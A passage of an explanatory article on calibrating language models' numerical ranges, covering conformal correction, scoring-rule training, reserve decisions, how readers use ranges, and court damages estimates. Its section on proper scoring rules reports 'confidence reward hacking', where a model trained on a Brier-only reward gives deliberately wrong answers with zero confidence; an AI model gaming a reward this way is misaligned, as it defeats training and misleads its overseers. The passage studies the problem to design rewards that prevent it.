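|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 100 | −20 |
| 40 to 50 | 48 | −2 |
| 60 to 90 | 50 | 10 |
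| 150 to 190 | 215 | 25 |

The second step is to sort the scores from n past cases from smallest to largest and pick the one whose position is the target level times (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.90 × 20 = 18, so the owner takes the 18th smallest score. This is the second largest score, which is 25 in this example.

The last step is to move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. A range of £80,000 to £120,000 becomes £55,000 to £145,000. If the 18th score were negative, the same rule would narrow the ranges, so the method also corrects models whose ranges are too wide.

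The new repair will also have an error score, unknown until the bill arrives. If the repair is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old score, in which case the widened range contains the bill. The method works even if the model's estimates are poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve.

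Higher targets need more past cases. For a 99% range based on 19 repairs, the position would be 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets the correction to infinity in this situation. A 99% range needs at least 99 past cases, because the position is 99 even with 98 cases. With exactly 99, the largest error determines the correction. The minimum is 19 cases for a 95% range and 9 for a 90% range.

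Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction is applied to the output of an existing forecaster and leaves the model unchanged, so good coverage afterwards is not evidence that the model can produce calibrated ranges by itself.

### Adding a fixed amount or scaling the width

Adding the same £25,000 to each end makes little sense when repairs vary from a broken window to a new roof. Hobor and colleagues therefore scaled the correction to the width of the model's range. They divided each past error by the full width of its range and chose one of these ratios by the same rule. For each new estimate, they multiplied the range's width by that ratio and extended the corrected range that far either side of the model's point estimate. Estimates with wider original ranges still get wider corrected ranges, so the method is useful only if those estimates do tend to have larger errors.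 It also can't help when the model gives a single value as its range, because any multiple of zero width is still zero.

Scaling raised the coverage of the models' 95% ranges from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset, but it made the ranges very wide. The scaling ratios were typically between 2 and 5. The formula puts each new limit that many old widths from the central estimate, so the new ranges are typically four to ten times as wide as the old ones, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe. For example, a range of £80,000 to £120,000 around £100,000 becomes £20,000 to £180,000 at a ratio of 2, and minus £100,000 to £300,000 at a ratio of 5.

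Part of that width may come from having so few past cases. Each group had at most 30, and with a 95% target the rule uses the largest ratio whenever there are between 19 and 38 cases. A single bad estimate could therefore set the width for a whole group. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases, but the 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

Epstein and colleagues added a fixed amount, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where adding 1 to the upper end multiplies it by ten. They set the correction using half of their questions and tested it on the other half. Coverage rose to nearly the requested level for every model. Averaged over three models, the interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The 99% ranges improved most because they had been furthest from their target coverage.

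The corrected 99% ranges were still of little practical use. Their average interval score was about 119, on a scale where a range from one to a trillion has a width of 12. Either the ranges span dozens of powers of ten, or the few remaining misses are off by that much. Some questions had answers as extreme as 10¹⁰⁰, and a correction large enough to cover the worst of them will make the other ranges far too wide.

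For repair bills, a correction on a logarithmic scale is a sensible compromise. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper on predicting the performance of AI models, measured errors on this scale. The user divides the lower end of the range by a factor and multiplies the upper end by the same factor. A factor of 1.3 turns £80,000 to £120,000 into about £62,000 to £156,000, and the lower end can't fall below zero. On any scale, widening both ends equally allows for a bias in the estimates without removing it, so the ranges end up wider than if the user had corrected the bias first.

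### Repeated queries and internal probabilities

A user with no past cases could ask the same question many times and combine the ranges. If Epstein and colleagues are right, each query shows a different slice of the model's distribution. For a 90% range, they propose taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. With 100 queries, those are roughly the fifth-lowest lower end and the fifth-highest upper end.

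With a β of 0.65, the lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The point 5% of the way along that stretch is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the percentile the user wanted. Epstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any β, so the user doesn't need to know how large the slice is. But they did not test the method on a real model. If the model gives nearly the same range every time, the combined range will be nearly the same too. Even a perfect reconstruction of the model's distribution won't help if that distribution is centred on the wrong figure.

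Token probabilities avoid the need for many queries where a company makes them available. The ranges that Epstein and colleagues built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the truth much more often than its written ranges, but some of the improvement came simply from being wider. The interval score, which charges for width, gives a more mixed result (lower is better):

| Level | Written range | Token probabilities | Written range after conformal correction |
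|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Using token probabilities made the score worse at the 90% level. The conformal correction did best at every level, so it is the better choice for a user who has past cases.

With an open model, researchers can estimate the spread of its answers from its hidden states. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and sampled its next number 100 times per sequence. They then trained a small separate network to predict the quantiles of those samples from the model's hidden states before it had written any digits. The predicted spread closely matched the spread of the samples. This method could save the computation needed for sampling, but it only recovers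 what the model would have answered, and the quantiles were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Training with proper scoring rules

Developers can also change the reward. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If its answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states exactly p. That expected reward is p², so the model also does better by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

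The point for a right answer is essential because the Brier score alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under the Brier score, a model that is 50% sure and says so loses 0.25 on average, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They found that it can happen on ordinary sets of questions when the reward allows it, and worked out which rewards rule it out. With the point included, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one earns 0.

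A good reward may not be enough if a model hardly ever states low confidence, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, from September 2026, found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers, and that training with the Brier reward left most of the concentration on a few high values in place. The paper proposes CalibSFT, an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were right, and 100% if that answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target level, learning the confidence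 from all of them but the reasoning only from the right ones.

For Qwen3-8B, the average calibration error in percentage points fell as follows:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT first, then the same reward | 8.6 | 18.2 |

Accuracy did not fall. The training questions were all mathematical, and the error on other subjects is still large at 18 points, so calibration learned in one field carries over only partly. The questions also have right-or-wrong answers, and there is no equivalent of CalibSFT yet for the width of a range.

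Two experiments from May 2026 come closer to numerical estimates because they rewarded a model for its whole distribution over how fast a program would run. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20B two versions of a program for graphics chips and asked how much faster the second would be. The model assigned probabilities to eight bands of speed-up. They compared a reward for choosing the right band with rewards that added a score for all eight probabilities.

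Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced calibration error from 0.44 to about 0.34, which is still poor, but it made stated confidence a much better guide to the size of the error. Rewarding only the right band had the opposite effect, and the model became confident about some forecasts that were far off. Adding the CRPS, which gives credit for near misses, helped calibration less than the Brier score did. The Brier score was also better for ranking programs by speed, where Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better. The model's single best guess became somewhat less accurate under all three rewards.

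Park and colleagues had a version of Qwen3-4B estimate a program's running time 12 times, then used the CRPS to score the 12 estimates as a set. Each estimate received credit according to how much worse the set's score would be without it. In their example, the truth is 5 and the three estimates are 3, 4 and 8. A squared-error reward ranks 8 last because it is furthest from the truth. Under their method, 8 receives more credit than 3 because it is the only estimate above the truth. Removing 8 worsens the set's score by 0.36, while removing 3 worsens it by only 0.11.

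Park and colleagues also trained models to predict memory use and three chemical properties. Averaged over the five tasks, the coverage of 90% intervals was 3 percentage points from its target with the new reward, 15 with ordinary imitation training and 42 with the squared-error reward. All three figures were measured after the same statistical adjustment of the spread. The estimates also became more accurate, which did not happen in Khan and colleagues' study. But these intervals come from the spread of repeated answers, and the programming tasks had about 6,000 training examples each, so someone with only 19 past repairs could not train a model this way.

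It is an open question whether training works better than a simple correction afterwards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, calls for comparing the two methods using the same model, data and computing budget.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The 90% guarantee is an average over both new cases and the sets of past cases a user might have. Someone whose 19 past repairs were unusually easy to estimate will get a correction that is too small. With 19 past repairs, there is about a one in twelve chance that the corrected ranges will contain fewer than 80% of future bills, even if the new repairs are of exactly the same kind. More cases reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), models picked sets of options on multiple-choice questions, and coverage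 ranged from about 86% to 94% depending on the set of past cases used, with a 90% target.

The same study shows that a correct guarantee can be of little use. To reach the target on the Arabic questions, the sets from one model, Jais, had to include around nine-tenths of the available options.

The guarantee also assumes that the new case is "exchangeable" with the old ones, meaning that nothing about it would make its error tend to be larger or smaller than theirs. If building costs have jumped since the 19 repairs, or if a storm has left every builder in the region fully booked, the old errors are too small and the corrected range will be too narrow. A new version of the model can also break the assumption. *Range-GRPO* (2026) deals with this problem during training, when a model's answers drift from those used to set the correction. The remedy is to give more weight to the past cases that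 most resemble the new ones. It helps only if there are enough such cases, and it can't account for a change the past cases don't contain, such as a new building regulation.

Estimates for unusually large projects need particular care. To test a correction, *Practical Scaling Laws* recommends choosing past cases that lie in the same direction as the prediction, which here means larger projects. Before relying on a range for a £5 million repair, for example, the owner could take a correction learned from repairs under £100,000 and check how well it worked on repairs between £100,000 and £1 million.

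Coverage can also be good on average but poor for one group. If 80% of an owner's buildings are houses and 20% are churches, ranges that contain the bill for 95% of the houses and 70% of the churches have 90% coverage overall. The owner would be wrong to rely on that 90% for a church. Correcting the ranges separately for each group would solve this, but each correction would have fewer past cases to use. Of 100 past repairs, about 20 would be to churches, which is enough for a 90% or 95% range but far too few for a 99% range.

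Many important decisions have no past cases. Somebody valuing a one-off loss could collect similar losses with known outcomes and ask the model to estimate those first. But if the outcomes are public, the model may have learned them in training, and its errors on them would then be smaller than its error on the new loss. The person would also have to judge, without help from the rank argument, whether these losses are similar enough to the new one.

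## When does uncertainty about a figure change the decision?

Even a well-calibrated range doesn't determine how much money to set aside. Suppose a leak from a company's plant has damaged its neighbours' buildings, and the company must reserve money to pay for the damage before it knows the bill. Its uncertainty about the loss follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The median loss is £200,000, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.2. The 90% range runs from about £28,000 to £1.44 million. For now, assume that this distribution is correct.

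### The best single figure depends on the cost of errors

A loss function assigns a penalty to every combination of estimate and outcome. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best figure is the median, which here is £200,000. Raising the reserve by £1 makes the error £1 smaller if the bill is higher than the reserve and £1 larger if it is lower, so each increase reduces the expected error until the two are equally likely.

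If the penalty is the squared error, the best figure is the mean. The expected squared error of a figure q is

variance of the loss + (q − mean)²

and only the second term depends on q. The mean here is about £411,000, more than twice the median, because a few very large losses pull it up. The bill will be lower than that about 73% of the time. Still, the mean is the right figure for anyone who has to budget for many such losses. An insurer with 1,000 similar claims can expect to pay about £411 million in total, and if it set aside the median for each, it would have less than half of what it needs.

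The distribution peaks at about £47,000, which is the most likely value in the sense that losses cluster most densely around it. So if the company asks a language model for its "best guess", £47,000, £200,000 and £411,000 are all defensible answers. The three would be equal for a symmetrical bell curve, but costs often have a long upper tail, so anyone asking for a cost estimate should specify which figure they want.

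None of these figures suits the company if a shortfall costs more than an excess. Suppose each unused £1 in the reserve costs 5p in lost returns, while each £1 of shortfall costs 20p in emergency borrowing. Raising the reserve by £1 saves 20p if the bill exceeds it and wastes 5p if it doesn't. Let F be the probability that the bill is no higher than the reserve. The increase pays as long as 20 × (1 − F) is greater than 5 × F, so the company should stop where they are equal:

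F = cost of too little ÷ (cost of too little + cost of too much) = 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.80

The best reserve is therefore the 80th percentile, which is 200,000 × e^(1.2 × 0.8416), or about £549,000. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so £4 and £1 would give the same answer as 20p and 5p. The rule also solves the newsvendor problem, where the cost of ordering too little is the profit lost on each missed sale.

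The quantile rule assumes that every pound of shortfall costs the same. When the bill exceeds £549,000, the average excess is about £766,000, which the 80th percentile alone does not show. If a shortfall that large would bankrupt the company, the last pounds of it cost far more than 20p each, and the reserve should be higher.

A range with guaranteed coverage may not give the quantile a decision needs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that research on conformal prediction prioritizes coverage over other properties a decision maker may want, such as keeping losses from errors small. For example, a corrected 90% range could meet its guarantee with all its misses on the upper side. The bill would then exceed the range's upper end 10% of the time, and a company that treated that end as the 95th percentile would run short twice as often as it planned.

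### What a spread that is too narrow costs

Language models' ranges are often too narrow, as Qin and Andriushchenko found for every model in their forecasting test. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found better results for five models, whose 80% ranges contained the reported effect 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, but GPT-5.1's did so only 65.3% of the time.

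Suppose the company asks a model that gets the median right but halves the log standard deviation, to 0.6. The model's 80th percentile is about £331,000. A reserve of that size falls short about 34% of the time, when the company meant to accept 20%. The harm depends on how lopsided the costs are:

| Cost of a shortfall ÷ cost of an excess | Intended chance of a shortfall | Correct reserve | Reserve with half the spread | Actual chance of a shortfall with half the spread |
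|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | £200,000 | £200,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | £549,000 | £331,000 | 34% |
| 9 | 10% | £931,000 | £431,000 | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | £1,440,000 | £537,000 | 21% |
| 99 | 1% | £3,260,000 | £808,000 | 12% |

If errors in both directions cost the same, the company needs only the median, so a spread that is too narrow does no harm. But if a shortfall costs 99 times as much as a surplus of the same size, the narrow spread leads the company to take twelve times the shortfall risk it intended.

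At the 4-to-1 ratio, the damage to the company's finances is smaller than one might expect. These are the average costs of several possible reserves under the true distribution, at 5p and 20p per pound:

| Reserve | Chance of a shortfall | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 (median) | 50% | £55,400 |
| £331,000 (80th percentile with half the spread) | 34% | £48,400 |
| £411,000 (mean) | 27% | £46,400 |
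| £549,000 (80th percentile) | 20% | £45,200 |

The model's reserve costs only about 7% more than the best one, because the average cost changes little when a reserve is somewhat above or below the best level. The company's expectations will be further off if it believes the model's distribution. It will expect errors to cost about £12,200 on average, a quarter of the true figure, and will plan for a typical shortfall of £153,000 when the real one is about £622,000.

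Halving the spread also lowers the mean, from £411,000 to about £239,000, even though the median stays correct. For a skewed quantity, overconfidence therefore also biases the mean. An insurer that checked only the model's medians against past claims would find no error but still collect far too little in premiums.

### Decisions that depend on a limit

Some decisions depend only on whether the figure passes a limit. Suppose the company's bank can call in its loans if the bill exceeds £1 million, which would cost the company a further £500,000. A standby credit line that prevents this costs £20,000. The credit line is worth buying if

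probability of passing the limit × £500,000 > £20,000

which is to say, if the probability is above 4%. Under the true distribution it is about 9%, so the company should buy. With half the spread it is only about 0.4%, and the company would turn the credit line down. An error that added 7% to the cost of the reserve reverses this decision.

The median and the width of the range matter here only because they affect the probability that the figure exceeds £1 million. The company could therefore ask the model for that probability instead of a range, although the probability of such an unlikely outcome is also hard to check against past cases.

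A wide range can also make no difference. Suppose the company can replace the faulty pipe for £8,000, and a second leak is almost certain if it doesn't, with damage drawn from the same distribution. The top of the range, £1.44 million, is about 50 times the bottom, £28,000, but the company should replace the pipe whichever end is nearer the truth. There is only about a 0.4% chance that the damage would be less than £8,000. If another firm estimated its damage at £7,000 to £9,000, that much narrower range wouldn't settle whether to pay £8,000 for a replacement, though the firm would lose little by choosing wrongly.

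### What more information is worth

Information has value for a decision if it could change what somebody does. A better estimate of the damage is worth practically nothing for the decision about the pipe, but it could be worth a good deal for setting the reserve. If the company knew the bill exactly, it would set aside that amount and avoid the average cost of £45,200, which is therefore the most a survey of the damage could be worth.

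A real survey would leave some doubt. Suppose it would halve the log standard deviation to 0.6 and shift the median to fit the evidence. The company would then set its reserve at the 80th percentile of its updated estimate, so the reserve would be high when the damage looked bad and low when it looked light. The average cost would fall to about £21,000, which makes the survey worth about £24,000 to the company. It is worth buying at £15,000 but not at £30,000, even though it would narrow the range.

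The survey and the overconfident model both produce a log standard deviation of 0.6, and a reader shown only the two ranges could not tell them apart. But the survey has moved the range towards the true value, whereas the model has only narrowed it around the same guess. The overconfident model would also lead the company to reject the survey, because if the company expects its errors to cost £12,200 on average, it will refuse to pay £15,000 even for perfect information.

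Sometimes the easiest way to learn more is to wait. *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics*, an article in *Significance*, separates transitory uncertainty, which shrinks as late data arrive, from permanent uncertainty, which comes from gaps such as people who never answer a survey. If builders' quotes will arrive next month, the company can set a provisional reserve and revise it then. Waiting won't help if the doubt concerns damage that nobody recorded. The article also describes conceptual uncertainty, which is about what a statistic measures. The company would face this if nobody had decided whether "the loss" includes the neighbours' lost rent, and it could resolve the question without collecting data.

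### What readers take from a model's answer

These calculations assume that the person deciding uses the stated uncertainty properly. Experiments suggest that people often don't, partly because models' answers don't show how uncertain the model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and judge how likely each answer was to be right. The participants saw the models' explanations but not their internal probabilities.

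Those internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers, so a page of working under a repair estimate may add to an owner's trust for no good reason.

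Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they counted only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, participants' judgments improved in both calibration and discrimination, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who has another option, such as paying for a survey or holding a larger reserve.

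A confidence label can mislead people as much as it helps them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the labels had no probabilities attached, so the experiment is closer to a test of discrimination. Each participant also saw both kinds of label mixed together, so nobody could learn to ignore the misleading ones, as a regular user of one model might.

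The way uncertainty is displayed also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays at several levels of detail. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the uncertainty of whole answers instead lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. When the display marked what the paper calls relations, a level in between, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

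### How readers use ranges

Those experiments used questions with right or wrong answers. A common worry about numerical advice is that giving a range makes the adviser look unsure, so people stop listening. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted sports results. Participants made their own forecast, then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a 75% range of 30 to 60.

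In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who admits uncertainty may be more believable, and that people may decide their own forecast is unreasonable if it falls outside the range.

Using a 75% range rather than a 95% range made no difference. Both ranges can describe the same forecast, so this isn't necessarily carelessness.

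van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, changed the width itself. Participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed, and some also saw a minimum and a maximum. Making this range half or twice as wide had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. They had little to judge it by, since the text gave no probability for the range and no other range to compare it with.

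In the first of their experiments, which also covered tigers in India and global warming, giving a numerical range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the people who reported it. Saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" reduced both kinds of trust, perhaps because this vaguer wording let readers imagine an error of any size. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study of forecast COVID-19 deaths in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

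People respond to the width of a range when they can compare it with other ranges. In *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a range from a simulated AI for each house, and revised their estimates. The ranges extended between 3% and 90% either side of the midpoint. The wider the range, the less people moved towards it. For the group told that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, the published regression implies that people whose first estimate lay outside the range moved about 84% of the way to its midpoint if it extended 10% either side, and about 61% if it extended 80%. When the first estimate was already inside the range, people moved only about 30% of the way, at almost any width.

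Both reactions are sensible if wider ranges go with larger errors. That was true in this experiment, because Holstein and colleagues placed the middle of each range further from the true price when the range was wider. If a model were overconfident, its narrow ranges would look precise and would be more likely to exclude people's own estimates, so the same reactions would move people further towards its figures than the figures' accuracy justifies.

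Participants relied on the AI's advice to a similar extent whether they were told that its uncertainty reflected variation in house prices or gaps in the AI's knowledge. In a second experiment, participants saw separate ratings for these two sources of uncertainty, and they were more likely to reject the advice outright when the uncertainty from price variation was high. When both ratings were "very high", the median participant did not change their estimate.

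### The preference for narrow ranges

Readers may also prefer a narrow range that is wrong to a wide one that is right. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes an experiment in which people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The participants knew that the correct answer was 159, but 90% still thought the narrow estimate was better.

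This choice is easier to defend than it sounds, because the narrow range misses by 9 and its midpoint is slightly closer to the truth than the wide range's. If both had been 90% ranges, the narrow one would also have had the better interval score (lower is better), at 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250. At the 95% level, the penalty for a miss doubles and the wide range scores better, at 250 against 370. The participants weren't given a confidence level, so they had to decide for themselves how much a miss should count. It would count for a great deal to the company with a loan limit just above the narrow range.

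The preference still puts pressure on anyone who gives estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, point out that a reader can reward a precise answer immediately but can reward an accurate one only once the truth is known. They asked 43 people for 95% ranges on general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The median participant's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The United Nations result also gives some support to the idea that preference training teaches language models to give narrow ranges.

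### Should an institution publish one number?

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years that governments and researchers report figures with far more certainty than they have. One of the main examples in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2010, the CBO and a congressional tax committee estimated that the health reforms known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017, they estimated that a bill to repeal part of those reforms would reduce deficits by $337 billion. They gave no range for either figure, although they wrote in the 2017 report that their estimates were uncertain.

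Such figures rest on guesses about how employers, patients, insurers and states will react to a new law. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach's view that revenue estimates for tax changes can be so uncertain that an honest analyst could report half the published number or twice as much. For the repeal bill, that range would run from about $170 billion to $670 billion. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, when official figures appear without any measure of error, some readers treat them as exact and the rest have to guess how large the errors are.

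Manski's practical objection is that false certainty leads to worse decisions. Like the company that turned down the survey, policy makers who believe a figure is exact see no reason to pay for research that would improve it. They also have no reason to hedge, for example by trying several policies on a small scale. Manski also worries that a budget office that claims more precision than it has may lose the trust of both parties when somebody exposes this.

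The usual objection to reporting uncertainty is that institutions need one number. Manski recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman saying at a conference in 1988 that clients need a point estimate and will not accept bounds. A former CBO director told Manski in 2010 that Congress would be very unhappy to receive official predictions with the uncertainty attached. One of several arguments that Manski thinks might lie behind such remarks is that the public cannot cope with uncertainty. He finds little support for this because people differ greatly in how they handle it. The experiments with ranges are also evidence against it as a general rule.

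A single figure also makes decisions simpler, but it can make them worse, as it would for a company that treated £200,000 as the bill and reserved exactly that. Coordination seems a stronger reason to use one. Members of Congress could hardly agree on a budget if each used a different figure for the same legislation, and an agreed figure lets them argue about something else. Manski accepts that false certainty may have some practical appeal in limited contexts like these, but not as a general practice.

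The reply is right that many decisions end in one number. A company's accounts contain one reserve, and a court that awards damages has to name one sum. But the company needed the whole distribution and its own costs to arrive at £549,000. With the same distribution, the insurer needs £411,000, and the bank mainly wants to know about the 9% chance of exceeding £1 million. An office that publishes a single figure for all of them has to choose whose costs to use. The CBO said in 2017 that its figure lies in the middle of the possible outcomes, but that doesn't settle the choice, because the middle could be the median or the mean.

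Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high figure, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles. He recommends this as a balance between simplicity and information, and doesn't claim it is the only right way to express the uncertainty. If the law requires a single figure, the CBO can keep one and place it within the range by a fixed convention. For the company's loss, that would mean publishing £43,000 and £931,000, with £200,000 as the official figure. A reader who knew the distribution was log-normal could calculate every other quantile from these, including the £549,000 the company needs.

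## How do courts put a figure on a loss that cannot be proved exactly?

A court that awards compensation has to order the defendant to pay one sum rather than a range, even when nobody can prove exactly how much the claimant lost. Often the loss depends on something that never happened, such as the price a customer would have paid if the suppliers had competed honestly. Courts have dealt with such cases for more than a century, and judges usually publish their reasons, so we can follow how they get from uncertain evidence to a single figure.

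### Proving a loss and measuring it

In most legal systems, the claimant must first prove, to the ordinary standard, that the defendant's wrong caused some loss. In English and US civil cases, that standard is usually "more likely than not". The court may then estimate the amount on weaker evidence.

The ordinary standard of proof would not work for the amount. If a loss lies somewhere between nothing and £1 million, any exact figure, such as £400,000, has only a tiny chance of being right. English courts don't award the median either, which is the largest sum that the loss more likely than not reached. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited* (2023) quotes an earlier judgment in which Mr Justice Marcus Smith wrote that an assessment of damages takes account of "all manner of risks and possibilities".

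Even the first step can involve a lot of estimation. The owners of London Array, a wind farm in the Thames Estuary, sued the cable maker Nexans over a cartel whose members had agreed who would win each contract. Nexans argued that the owners had to show which manufacturer would have made a lower bid without the cartel. The tribunal that heard the case could not name one, but found it "entirely likely" that some manufacturer would have. In the Court of Appeal's *Nexans France SAS & Anr v London Array Ltd & Ors* (2026), Lord Justice Green held that this was enough and refused permission to appeal.

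A lower bid can be more likely than not even if no particular company was likely to make one. The cartel had ten members besides Nexans. If each had an independent 10% chance of making a lower bid, the probability that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Reasonable certainty in the United States

US courts require a claimant to prove damages with "reasonable certainty", a rule that matters most for lost profits. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied it in *Rombola v. Cosindas* (1966), a case about a racehorse. Rombola had agreed to train and race Cosindas's horse, Margy Sampson, for about a year, paying all expenses and keeping 75% of the prize money. In October 1963, just before six races at Suffolk Downs, Cosindas took the horse away.

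Nobody could know what the horse would have won, but it had a long record. It had run 25 races for Rombola that year, won ten and taken prize money in 20, earning about $12,000. It ran 29 races the following year and earned money at nearly the same rate. The court held that Rombola could use this record to prove lost profits. The horse might have won nothing at Suffolk Downs, but the court said every business venture carries that risk.

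The court did not set a sum, but the horse's earnings give a rough one. The horse had earned $480 a race, so six races would have brought in $2,880, of which Rombola's share was $2,160, less any expenses saved. The estimate depends heavily on which record is used. In the year before the contract, the horse had earned only $400 to $450 in four races, and at that rate Rombola would have lost less than $500. The results from the year afterwards suggest that 1963 was not just a lucky season. The estimate also assumes that the six races offered similar prizes and rivals to the earlier 25.

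A new business has no past profits from which to estimate what it lost. In *Kenford Co. v. County of Erie* (1986), New York's highest court refused to award a company the profits it had expected from managing a domed stadium that the county had agreed to build but never built. The company had detailed expert projections, but they covered 20 years of a business that had never opened.

The US Supreme Court has been more generous to claimants in competition cases. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), a manufacturer said that three rivals had conspired to drive it out of business by cutting prices. The Court held that a claimant gets nothing for harm that may not have come from the wrong, but if the harm certainly did and only its size is uncertain, an approximate figure is enough, provided it is a reasonable inference from the evidence and not a guess.

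In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), film distributors had made an independent Chicago cinema wait for new films until its competitors had shown them. Over five years, the cinema took in about $116,000 less than a similar cinema that got the films sooner, and about $126,000 less than its earlier receipts suggested it would. The jury awarded $120,000, which the trial judge tripled, as US competition law requires. The Supreme Court upheld the award because a wrongdoer should "bear the risk of the uncertainty which his own wrong has created".

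Each comparison in *Bigelow* had an obvious weakness. The other cinema might have been better run, and the earlier years might have been better for all cinemas. These weaknesses are different, so the close agreement between the two figures is stronger evidence than either figure alone. The principle about wrongdoers is harder to apply when the estimates are far apart, because it doesn't determine how much of the doubt the defendant should bear.

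US federal judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose 2025 edition includes the chapter *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025). The chapter lists "uncertainty and speculation" among the limitations on damages, alongside harm that is too remote and losses the claimant could have avoided. It describes the disputes over these limitations without taking sides. In its framework, damages are the difference between the claimant's actual position and where the claimant would have been "but for" the wrong. Only the actual position can be observed, so every estimate depends partly on a hypothetical one.

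Much of the argument about uncertain estimates in US courts takes place before trial. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to have sufficient facts and a reliable method, and to apply the method reliably. Allen and colleagues list too few observations as one reason an estimate might fail this test, and say motions to exclude damages experts have become fairly common. An estimate can also fail, however precise, because it measures the wrong thing. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a damages model because it included losses from conduct that was no longer part of the case.

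### The broad axe and written powers to estimate

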